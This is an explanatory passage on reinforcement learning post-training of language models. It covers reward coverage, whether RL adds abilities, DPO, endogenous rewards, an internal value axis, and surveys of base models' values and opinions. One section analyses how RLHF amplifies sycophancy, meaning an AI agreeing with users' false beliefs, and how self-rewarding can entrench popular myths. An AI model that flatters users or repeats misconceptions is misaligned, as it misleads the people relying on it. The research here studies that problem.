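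A response that hasn't been sampled can still become more probable, because the same parameters produce every response and reinforcing one affects others like it. Coverage therefore doesn't set an absolute limit on what the model can learn, but it largely determines how long it takes to get a training signal.

### The chance of a target output before and after training

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by rewarding several Qwen models for producing one exact film quotation about a box of chocolates. They estimated the quotation's probability from 10,000 samples before and after training. They also made a version of each model with a higher starting probability by first fine-tuning it on a mixture of quotations that included the target.

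| Model | Unmodified, before → after | Fine-tuned on the quotation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |

In a third version of each model, fine-tuning had suppressed the quotation to 0.00%, where it stayed. The largest model did worst among the unmodified ones, so the outcome depended on the starting probability rather than general ability.

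With a reward of 1 for the quotation and 0 otherwise, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the quotation by exp(1/β), whatever the starting odds. But in the three unmodified models that produced the quotation, the odds rose by factors of about 27,000, 23 and 2.3. Unless the penalty differed greatly between runs, most of that difference came from how often each model happened to produce the quotation during training.

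Clay and colleagues also trained a model on a single competition problem that it solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised its success rate to 10.2%, while giving credit for each of five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. They conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviour with vanishing support in the base model, but 3.9% is not vanishing, and a version that started at 0% collected more and more partial credit without ever reaching the answer.

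### Adding abilities or amplifying them

Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether reinforcement learning can do more than amplify behaviours the base model already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The comparison used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

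Lucky guesses do not explain the base model's success, since the researchers read its answers to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found a sound derivation for 24 of them. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained models' answers, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek R1 outperformed the base model throughout, so demonstrations can evidently add solutions that a model would hardly ever sample.

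The solution to the penalised objective raises the chance of success on every problem, so pass@k should rise for every k. If a trained model falls behind the base model, the loss must come from the training process, perhaps because updates that help with one problem remove approaches needed for another. Yue and colleagues mostly trained without a KL penalty, but when they added a very weak one, pass@128 was much lower still. *What Broke & Why* reports a similar trade-off in a 14-billion-parameter model, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

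An odder result seemed to support the case for amplification. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Correct rewards added 29.1 points, and rewarding only wrong answers added 24.1. The same spurious rewards produced little improvement in Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

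Random rewards carry no information, so the improvement must come from something the model already did. Shao and colleagues point to its habit of reasoning in Python code, which it could not run. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for other answers. If each kind of answer had kept its accuracy, switching entirely to code would have added only 11.5 points, about half of the gain.

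In the February 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues argue that random updates can add up to a drift towards behaviour that was already probable. The training algorithm ignores updates that would move a token's probability more than a set proportion, often 20%, from its value at the start of a step. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 20%, so the upper limit never affects it, but the lower limit still blocks some downward updates.

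Critics have offered other explanations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to memorised test answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how varied the output is, using training data it describes as free of overlap with Qwen's. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that many such gains are measured against baselines that are too low, and that training should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples. One result in the original paper supports the memorisation explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on a 2024 mathematics contest, but on the 2025 contest, written after the models' training data ended, no substitute for correct rewards added more than 4.5 points.

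Clay and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the prompts. Random rewards helped the Qwen model when the training used 100 mathematics prompts, but not when it used 10,000 varied chat prompts. An OLMo model trained with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts fell from 86% to about 32% on grade-school problems, though its other abilities mostly survived. In both models, random rewards on a narrow set of prompts seem to have made the output less varied, which helps only if the answers the model favours are good.

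Several studies from 2026 report that reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model can solve. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at intermediate points. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on grade-school problems from about 2% to 18%. It also raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. That share fell only when supervised fine-tuning came first, so Bansal and colleagues attribute the narrowing to fine-tuning. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues, who allowed many more than 32 attempts, saw narrowing in mathematics models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning.

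The evidence from agents, which act over several steps, points the same way but varies in strength. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a model a search tool and questions that required one search to build on another. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the original solved 77. The trained model solved five that the original missed and missed one that the original solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect, in which a trained search agent scored higher with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that trained agents stay ahead as attempts increase, across several algorithms and models. Small chances of error add up over a long task,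 so an agent may have every skill it needs and still almost never finish. Training that makes each step more reliable could then look as if it had added a new ability.

Factual recall behaves more like simple amplification. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), trained models recalled facts much more often than base models when given up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256.

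In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do, and tested this with two operations on strings of digits. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly but never saw the two combined, and none solved a single held-out combination in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning did not help two of them, but it raised the third's success rate to 48%. According to its logs, the third model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts before training, which gave reinforcement learning enough to start from. After training on 100 worked combinations, one of the failed models could solve 6% of the problems in one attempt. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 45%, and raised the share solved within 64 attempts from 18% to 48%.

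Rare successes can grow this quickly because the growth compounds. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a model either works through the steps and is right, or guesses and is right half the time. If each round of training keeps only the correct responses, the odds of working through the steps double, so a model that does so once in a thousand attempts would do so more than a third of the time after nine rounds. The paper's theorem requires only that worked examples are not exponentially rare in the pretraining data.

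All these experiments used small or medium-sized models and modest amounts of reinforcement learning, so they cannot show what much longer training could achieve. At this scale, they suggest that reinforcement learning can build on occasional successes to produce reliable, and even new, combinations of skills, but only if the model sometimes succeeds at least partly.

### What this means for values

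Nothing in the formula distinguishes an ability from a value. A tendency to admit mistakes or to flatter users also has some probability under the base model, and training changes it by the same rule. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. If p is the base probability of agreeing, the change after training is

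$$\Delta p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) for responses that agree and responses that don't. Agreement becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger, even if nobody meant to reward it.

Suppose agreeing responses always score 0.5 higher and β is 0.5, so the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of 2.7. A model that agreed half the time will then agree 73% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time will reach only 2.7%. A base model that is confident of the facts therefore has some protection. This protection weakens as β falls, because a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can dominate the average. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement higher and that this shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

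The same applies to good tendencies. If a base model already corrects users politely in one response out of fifty, a modest reward can make this its usual behaviour, and the reward model only has to score those responses above the others. If the base model almost never does this, developers have to supply demonstrations or reward partial steps towards it.

Sampling also limits what training can remove. A harmful habit that appears in one response per million will be absent from a run of 100,000 responses about nine times in ten. In those runs, the reward model never scores the habit, even if it would penalise it heavily, so the habit keeps roughly its base probability unless training on related behaviour happens to reduce it.

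## Reading a reward from the model itself

Developers can also compute a reward from a language model itself, without training a separate reward model. Researchers have described three quantities as a reward hidden in the model: the ratio between two models' probabilities for the same text, a score inferred from one model's next-token predictions, and a direction in a model's activations that tracks how well a task is going. Only the score from next-token predictions is supposed to come from pretraining alone, and it mostly measures how likely people are to write a given text.

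### The log-ratio of two models

The solution to the KL-penalised objective gives the best model for a known reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a known model is best:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

In the earlier example with three responses and β = 1, training moved the probabilities from 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001 to 0.757, 0.226 and 0.0169. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probabilities are −0.17, 0.83 and 2.83. The rewards were 0, 1 and 3, so each log-ratio is 0.17 below its reward, and this difference is log Z.

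Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because it sums over every possible response. However, it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(A|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(B|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B|x)}\right)$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this into a training method, usually called DPO. It uses the same loss as a reward model, but with this probability, where A is the preferred response. The assistant therefore learns from the labels directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. For each pair, the parameters move in proportion to

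$$\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_B-\hat r_A)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(B|x)\big]$$

where r̂ is β times the log-ratio. As in reward modelling, the factor in front gives most weight to wrongly ranked pairs, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without it. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning against a separate reward model.

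In DPO, the log-ratio's preferences come from the labels and from how the network generalises from them. When training begins, the assistant and the reference model are identical, so the log-ratio is zero for every response and expresses no preference. The paper's subtitle, which calls a language model "secretly a reward model", is easy to misread as a claim about pretraining. The log-ratio tends to generalise less well to unfamiliar text than a reward model with its own output layer, even when both use the same data and starting model.

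A log-ratio also exists for any two models that give every text some probability, and each model is exactly optimal when its log-ratio relative to the other is used as the reward. Finding such a reward therefore isn't evidence that anyone trained the model towards it. The log-ratio is still useful for measuring how two models differ, as in a comparison of Llama and Gemma described later, but it can't be used to compare answers to different prompts, because the missing Z(x) changes with the prompt.

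### A reward inferred from next-token predictions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from observed behaviour. If a walker regularly takes a longer route along the river, an observer may infer that the walker likes the river. The same reasoning can apply to text if each token is a choice by the writer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes pretraining as behaviour cloning, which means copying the writer's choices without inferring the goal behind them.

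The two approaches are closely related. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) rewrites an existing inverse reinforcement learning method as next-token training plus one extra term, which ties each token's probability to the change in estimated value from one position to the next. Setting the weight of that term to zero leaves ordinary next-token training. In fine-tuning, the method gave similar or better performance than plain imitation and more varied outputs.

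Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, went further and derived a reward from a model that has only learned to predict text. They call it the endogenous reward. Let s_t be the prompt and all tokens so far, and a_t the next token. Suppose a writer values each possible token at Q(s, a), which includes the value of everything that could follow it, and chooses with some randomness α:

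$$\pi(a|s)=\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\alpha}\right),\qquad V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a')}{\alpha}\right)$$

V(s) is the value of having reached this point in the text. A language model's probabilities have this form, with its raw next-token scores (logits) in place of Q.

Adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text. The value of a token is therefore its immediate reward plus the value of the next position, and the reward is

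$$r(s_t,a_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})$$

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that makes the observed text score as high as possible relative to V(s₁), the value at the start. With the value after the last token set to zero, the terms rearrange:

$$\sum_t\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]-V(s_1)=\sum_t\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big]=\alpha\sum_t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the log-probability that pretraining already maximises. Pretraining therefore solves the inverse problem too, and a developer can put the model's logits into the formula for r. Adding up the rewards for a whole response y gives

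$$\hat r(x,y)=\alpha\log\hat\pi(y|x)+V(s_1)$$

where π̂ is the pretrained model. V(s₁) depends only on the prompt, so the endogenous reward ranks two responses to the same prompt by their total log-probability. The derivation thus ends at the quantity that the model was trained to predict, with a new interpretation. This interpretation depends on an assumption that *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states plainly: the training text has to consist of near-optimal demonstrations by experts.

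### How well the endogenous reward performs

On RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired responses, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked the better response 70.2% of the time. The best of four trained reward models reached 70.1%, and the same Qwen model reached at most 64.6% when asked to judge the responses. The endogenous reward did best on chat, where it scored 84.7% against 69.5% for the best trained model, but the trained model was ahead on mathematics, code and safety. On the benchmark's hardest pairs, the endogenous reward scored 49.4%, no better than guessing.

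This is an impressive result for a method with no training of its own, but it is weak evidence about pretraining. The Qwen model had already been through post-training, so its probabilities reflected its developers' idea of a good answer as well as the habits of human writers. The score also differed from the one in the derivation. Li and colleagues multiplied each token's reward by a discount factor, so that from about the fiftieth token on, each token counted for 3% as much as the first. With unequal weights, the V terms no longer cancel, and the score depends heavily on how a response opens. Without some such adjustment, long responses would be at a disadvantage, because every extra token lowers the total log-probability.

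The endogenous reward also changes with the prompt. Given an instruction describing academic preferences, the model agreed with the academic labels in a test set 76.9% of the time. With an instruction about entertainment, agreement fell to 30.4%. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage because users could adapt the reward to their own values. It also means that each prompt produces its own endogenous reward, so no single one can count as the model's values.

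In a further experiment, Li and colleagues used a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reward the same model during reinforcement learning. The trained model's average score over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. This time the model was a base model, but Shao and colleagues had raised its mathematics score by more than 20 points with random rewards. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the endogenous reward distinguishes good mathematics from bad.

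### When a misconception is more common than the truth

Suppose a user asks how much of the brain people use. A base model might give a probability of 0.6 to the popular myth, "ten percent", and 0.3 to the correct answer, "virtually all of it". With α = 1, the endogenous reward is higher for the myth by log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the myth would win 67% of comparisons, which equals its share of the two answers' combined probability (0.6/0.9).

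Reinforcement learning then makes the error more frequent. If the same base model supplies both the reward and the reference for the KL penalty, the exact solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

At β = 0.25 the exponent is 5, so odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the myth become 32 to 1. Li and colleagues used a β of 0.01 in their mathematics experiment, which would give an exponent of 101 if training reached the optimum and every token counted equally.

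The derivation fails here because it assumes that writers don't make mistakes. People who write that we use ten percent of our brains are usually trying to tell the truth but are mistaken. Inverse reinforcement learning uses only the text, so it interprets their false belief as a preference for saying "ten percent". Similarly, if insults are more common than apologies in some kind of online argument, the insult gets the higher reward in that context, whatever the participants think of it afterwards.

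A better prompt can help. An opening such as "According to neuroscientists" may well make the correct answer the more probable one, because the model now predicts better-informed writers. But the developer has to know which writers to trust, and such a prompt doesn't help where the experts are wrong too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reward itself for false or harmful text that fits the patterns it has learned. They suggest adding occasional corrections from people or fixed rules.

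Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, call the problem "mimetic bias" and propose a remedy for reasoning tasks. Their method samples several solutions, keeps those whose final answers pass a check, and rewards the model for staying close to what those solutions have in common. They report 8.5% to 14.2% better reasoning accuracy than with standard endogenous rewards. Without the check, rewarding agreement among samples would reinforce shared errors such as the myth about the brain.

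In the example, DPO can reward the correct answer over the myth if the preference labels are right. Suppose that training on preference pairs raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.8 and lowers that of the myth from 0.6 to 0.1. With β = 1, the log-ratio is 0.98 for the correct answer and −1.79 for the myth. If the labellers believed the myth, the log-ratio would be higher for the myth. Rafailov and colleagues use a similar case to explain why preference training is needed. They want a model to learn about a misconception that half of people believe without repeating it in half of its answers on the subject.

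### The bias towards trivial text

In open-ended writing, the most probable text is often true but dull. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) show in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* why rewarding log-probability produces such text. At any point in a text, the expected reward is the average log-probability of the possible next tokens, weighted by how often the assistant chooses each. The assistant maximises this average by always choosing the token with the highest log-probability. Training therefore pushes it towards stock phrases and makes its output less varied, an effect Wang, Hou and colleagues call triviality bias.

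Their correction uses two versions of one model: a generalist π_b, and a specialist π_s made by fine-tuning the generalist on good examples of the desired kind of text. The reward for token a after text s is

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi_s(a|s)+k\,\big(1-\pi_s(a|s)\big)^{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_s(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}$$

with k = 3 and λ = 2 in the main experiments. The last factor is a log-ratio like the one in DPO, and it is positive for tokens that the specialist uses more than the generalist. The factor before it shrinks towards zero when the specialist is already nearly certain of a token.

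Suppose the specialist and the generalist both give an obvious token a probability of 0.9. Its reward is log 0.9 = −0.11, and the correction adds nothing. A more distinctive token has a probability of 0.2 under the specialist and 0.05 under the generalist. Its log-probability is −1.61, but the correction adds 3 × 0.64 × 1.39 = 2.66, for a total of 1.05, so it has a higher reward than the obvious token. A token with a probability of 0.2 under both models stays at −1.61, because the correction doesn't reward a token just for being rare.

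The table shows benchmark scores after each stage of training. The writing model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Task | Starting model | After fine-tuning | With endogenous reward | With corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long texts | 74.7 | 83.1 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| Literature and arts | 54.0 | 63.1 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen | 19.1 | 44.1 | 48.9 | 50.2 |
| Mathematics, Llama | 17.6 | 30.9 | 31.9 | 33.6 |

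The uncorrected reward still improved on the fine-tuning results in every row, so triviality bias makes it less useful but not worthless. The correction adds another one to three points, but most of the total improvement comes from fine-tuning on good examples. Other language models graded the writing, so human readers might not notice the difference.

When Wang and colleagues removed the log-probability term and kept only the correction, the score for long texts fell to 76.2, well below that of fine-tuning alone. Likelihood under the specialist evidently keeps the text coherent, though it is a poor guide to which coherent text is best. In a separate test, three language models picked the best sentences from each text in a set. The sentences with the highest corrected rewards included 35.8% of these picks, while those with the highest uncorrected rewards included 20.7%.

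What the correction can do about the myth depends on the fine-tuning examples, which supply its new information. If fine-tuning leaves the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.3, the myth still gets the higher reward. Suppose instead that the examples lower the myth to 0.5 and raise the correct answer to 0.4, and that each answer counts as a single token. The corrected rewards are then −0.83 for the myth and −0.61 for the correct answer, so the correct answer gets the higher reward even though it is still less probable. The method can thus amplify a small improvement already made by choosing good examples.

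### An internal estimate of progress

The remaining quantity comes from a model's internal activations. In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from then on, so a chess position has a high value if the player is likely to win. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a similar quantity in Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

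The researchers used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and learns after each attempt only whether it succeeded. For the first paragraph written after the player works out the criterion, they averaged the model's activations over the tokens after the criterion was met and subtracted the average over the tokens before that point. The value axis is the mean of these differences across conversations, and projecting the model's activations onto it gives the internal value at any point in a text.

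The axis tracked confidence in quite different tasks. On 455 competition mathematics questions, internal value was higher when the model went on to say that its answer was correct, and it dropped just before the model changed its approach. On programming problems, it was usually higher for correct code than for corrupted versions. The axis also influences the model's behaviour. When the researchers pushed the activations towards high value, the model reconsidered less often and wrote fewer comments in its code. Pushing them towards low value had the opposite effect.

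To see whether preference training changes internal value, Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 versions of the model, each to choose a particular word from a list. The preferred word had the highest internal value among the options in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. When they trained ten versions to avoid a word, that word had the lowest value in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%. The change carried over to ordinary sentences, where internal value rose about 25 times as much for preferred words as for control words. Models told to use their preferred word in variable names also wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as if the word had made them more confident.

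The shift is real but modest. Although DPO had trained the model to choose the preferred word every time, another word still had the highest internal value in nearly two thirds of trials. Raising the internal value of an option in the user's list also didn't make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the assistant's confidence in what it is doing rather than how desirable it finds a word. A model could presumably have high internal value while confidently repeating the myth about the brain, though they did not test this.

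Other evidence suggests that such signals exist in more than one model. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu and Yuksekgonul, 2026) reports a small set of "value neurons" whose activity predicts success, and "dopamine neurons" that respond when the chance of success changes between steps. It is unclear how much of this comes from pretraining. Jiang and colleagues did not study where their axis comes from, but they found that post-training affects it. After post-training, questions such as whether Taiwan is part of China had some of the lowest internal values, a pattern absent in the base model.

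### What each quantity measures

A finding that a model "rewards" flattery could therefore mean three things. A high endogenous reward means flattery is likely in that context, given the text the model was trained on. For a base model, this reflects human writing, and people often write things they would not endorse. A high log-ratio means one model flatters more than another, so it measures only what changed between them, not habits they share. High internal value means the model predicts success at its current task while it flatters, whether or not the task is a good one.

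## Knowing what people value and preferring it

A language model can predict what people value without sharing those values. Pretraining rewards only the prediction, so a base model's knowledge of human morality is weak evidence about how it will behave. Many tests don't distinguish knowing values from holding them, because a model's answer to a question may express a preference or just a good guess about what people say.

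### Four meanings of "having values"

A claim that a model has some value can mean any of four things:

1. The model predicts people's value judgements, for example that most people would condemn a driver who leaves an injured cyclist in the road.
2. It gives a sound judgement when asked, meaning one that good reasons support.
3. It tends to act on the value, for example by warning a user about a danger the user hasn't mentioned. This is a disposition.
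4. It has stable preferences, so it ranks outcomes the same way when only the wording, the order of the options or some other irrelevant detail changes.

A novelist can write a saint and a murderer equally convincingly. She has to know what each would say and how readers will judge them. We can't infer from this knowledge whether she would return a lost wallet, because she understands both characters and they would act differently. A base model is in a similar position because its next-token prediction loss falls when it predicts the murderer's next sentence well, just as it does for the saint's.

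Unlike the novelist, who acts as herself outside her books, a base model only continues text, so it may have no single set of values behind its characters.

The other properties can also occur without one another. A model trained only on text from a society that accepted child labour would correctly predict that people there approve of it, but the prediction would be no guide to whether they should. Many people give excellent advice about drinking and don't follow it, and a consistent bigot's preferences are stable but still bad.

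### How well models predict value judgements

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, an early benchmark of moral knowledge. It tests whether a model can predict judgements that most people share about short scenarios involving justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. The paper described the ability of 2020 models as "promising but incomplete".

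A high score on such a test is evidence that a model can predict people's judgments. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that no benchmark could establish that an AI system is ethical, and that researchers should instead talk about values and state whose values they mean. The argument relies partly on views about the objectivity of ethics that many philosophers would dispute. But it is hard to deny the weaker claim that a perfect score means the model's answers match those of the people who labelled the test.

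Predicting how groups differ is harder than predicting judgements that nearly everyone shares, and the evidence on how well recent models do it is mixed. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) told an instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters that it was a particular American politician and had it choose between policies. The preferences it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those it gave as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The same parameters can therefore produce very different value profiles depending on the prompt. However, the experiment didn't compare these preferences with the politicians' own answers, so it doesn't establish that the profiles were accurate.

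Models do worse in comparisons with real survey data. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models produced similar profiles for different countries, near the middle of almost all six cultural scales and far from the reference values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five leading models to answer 180 survey questions as people from 15 countries would. On average, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. When the researchers optimised the prompts on real answers, the ratio was still 1.9.

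Part of that gap may come from the scoring. A country's figure is presumably an average over many people, while a model had to pick one of four options. On a scale from 0 to 1 the options are a third apart, so even the best choice can be 0.17 away from the average, which is more than the standard deviation between countries (0.114). The models may contain more information about national differences than the ratio suggests, but they clearly didn't reproduce those differences well.

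The best evidence about base models comes from an experiment with a different purpose. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (October 2026) fine-tuned three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. When the training answers favoured one party, the models also moved towards that party on questions outside the training set. The shift on these new questions was smaller and levelled off once about 70% of the training answers came from one side. To generalise like this, a model must have learned something about which opinions go together, probably mostly from pretraining text.

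Developers can use a base model's predictions of what people value as training labels. Researchers disagree about whether knowing human values makes a model easier to align. Both issues depend on what, if anything, a base model prefers.

### Why a base model's preferences are hard to measure

Liu and colleagues also tested their three models before any fine-tuning. They numbered the options and took the number with the highest next-token score as the model's answer. In every set of questions, each model chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time, whether it was the liberal answer or the conservative one. The researchers therefore did not treat these answers as evidence of the models' values. They attributed the pattern to the models not yet having learned to answer in the required format.

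This may not be the whole explanation. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave factual multiple-choice questions to base models that included two of the same three, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Post-training changed accuracy on a broad test of knowledge by only a few points, so base models can evidently use a multiple-choice format when one option is correct and the prompt suits them. On a question of opinion, they may have little basis in the text for preferring any option, and a slight tendency to pick the first can then decide every answer.

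Suppose a model has no leaning among four options, but being listed first adds 0.5 to an option's logit. The first option then gets a probability of

$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+3}=0.35$$

and the others get about 0.22 each. A researcher who recorded only the most probable answer would see the first option win every time. If the researcher asked the question in every order and averaged the probabilities, each answer would come out at 0.25, and any real leaning would become visible.

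Averaging over orders solves only this problem. Researchers look for values in a model's output in four main ways, and each method misses something.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire with fixed answers | How close a model's answers are to those of surveyed groups | Whether the model states a view or predicts a typical respondent |
| Probabilities of value words | Differences between base models, without any need to follow a format | Whether a likely word is one the model would act on |
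| Free completions | The range of views a base model produces, and their reasons | A single score, unless a person or another model grades the text |
| Forced choices between outcomes | Whether many choices fit one consistent ranking | Indifference, unless the design allows for it |

In all of these methods the model only writes about values, so researchers don't observe a disposition directly. To test a disposition, they have to give the model a task in which the value matters but isn't the subject. Base models are poor at carrying out tasks, which is one reason most such tests use assistants.

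Word probabilities suit base models best, because pretraining taught them to predict words. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) ranked 82 nouns by their probability as the next word after prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some nouns concerned agency (individual achievement and freedom) and others communion (relationships with other people). With positive prompts, agency words ranked higher in the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B than in that of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and communion words ranked higher in Gemma. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing.

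Given the reversal, the two models must differ in which words they associate with good and bad. If Llama simply used agency words more often, it would rank them higher in both kinds of prompt. But this comparison between models doesn't establish that either of them cares about freedom or love.

Free completions don't require a list of words or options, but they are harder to score. Yao and colleagues did not use them because a second model would have had to grade the text, and its own behaviour would have affected the results. Even with fixed options, the Mistral base model they tested gave no letter for up to a tenth of the questions in some sets.

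### Whose opinions the models reflect

The best-known study of opinions in base models treats the model's whole distribution of answers as its opinion. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of the American public by the Pew Research Center. For each question they read the model's probabilities for the answers and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Their measure of agreement between a model m and a group G over a set of questions Q is

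$$A=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W(D_m(q),D_G(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

where N is the number of answers and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability one has to move, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the answer scale. If everyone in a group says "a great deal", a model that says "a fair amount" is therefore closer to the group than one that says "not at all". A score of 1 means identical distributions.

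Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. As far as they could tell from public information, four were base models. The table gives scores for two OpenAI base models and for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback.

| Group | ada, base | davinci, base | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
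| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base models were closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, educated and well-paid people. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models resemble one another because they all learned from snapshots of the internet. They also note that the tuned models' leaning fits what OpenAI reported about the contractors for InstructGPT, but they couldn't confirm the link because OpenAI had not published the data behind its commercial models.

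The overall scores are easy to misread because a model that spreads its probability evenly can outscore one that correctly picks a group's most popular answer. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a group choose the four answers to a question, in that order. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.25 scores 0.83, while one that gives the most popular answer a probability of 1 scores 0.67. This is probably part of the reason the small model ada did better than text-davinci-003, which often gave a single answer a probability above 0.99 and put President Biden's approval at more than 99%.

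The same effect could explain some of the base models' apparent agreement with particular groups. A model with nearly even probabilities will be closest to whichever group is most divided, whatever that group believes. The differences between groups are also small, with a gap of 0.001 between liberals and conservatives for davinci. The shift after tuning is larger and harder to explain this way. The gap for text-davinci-003 is 0.038, and on contentious subjects its answers matched the most common answers of liberals and moderates.

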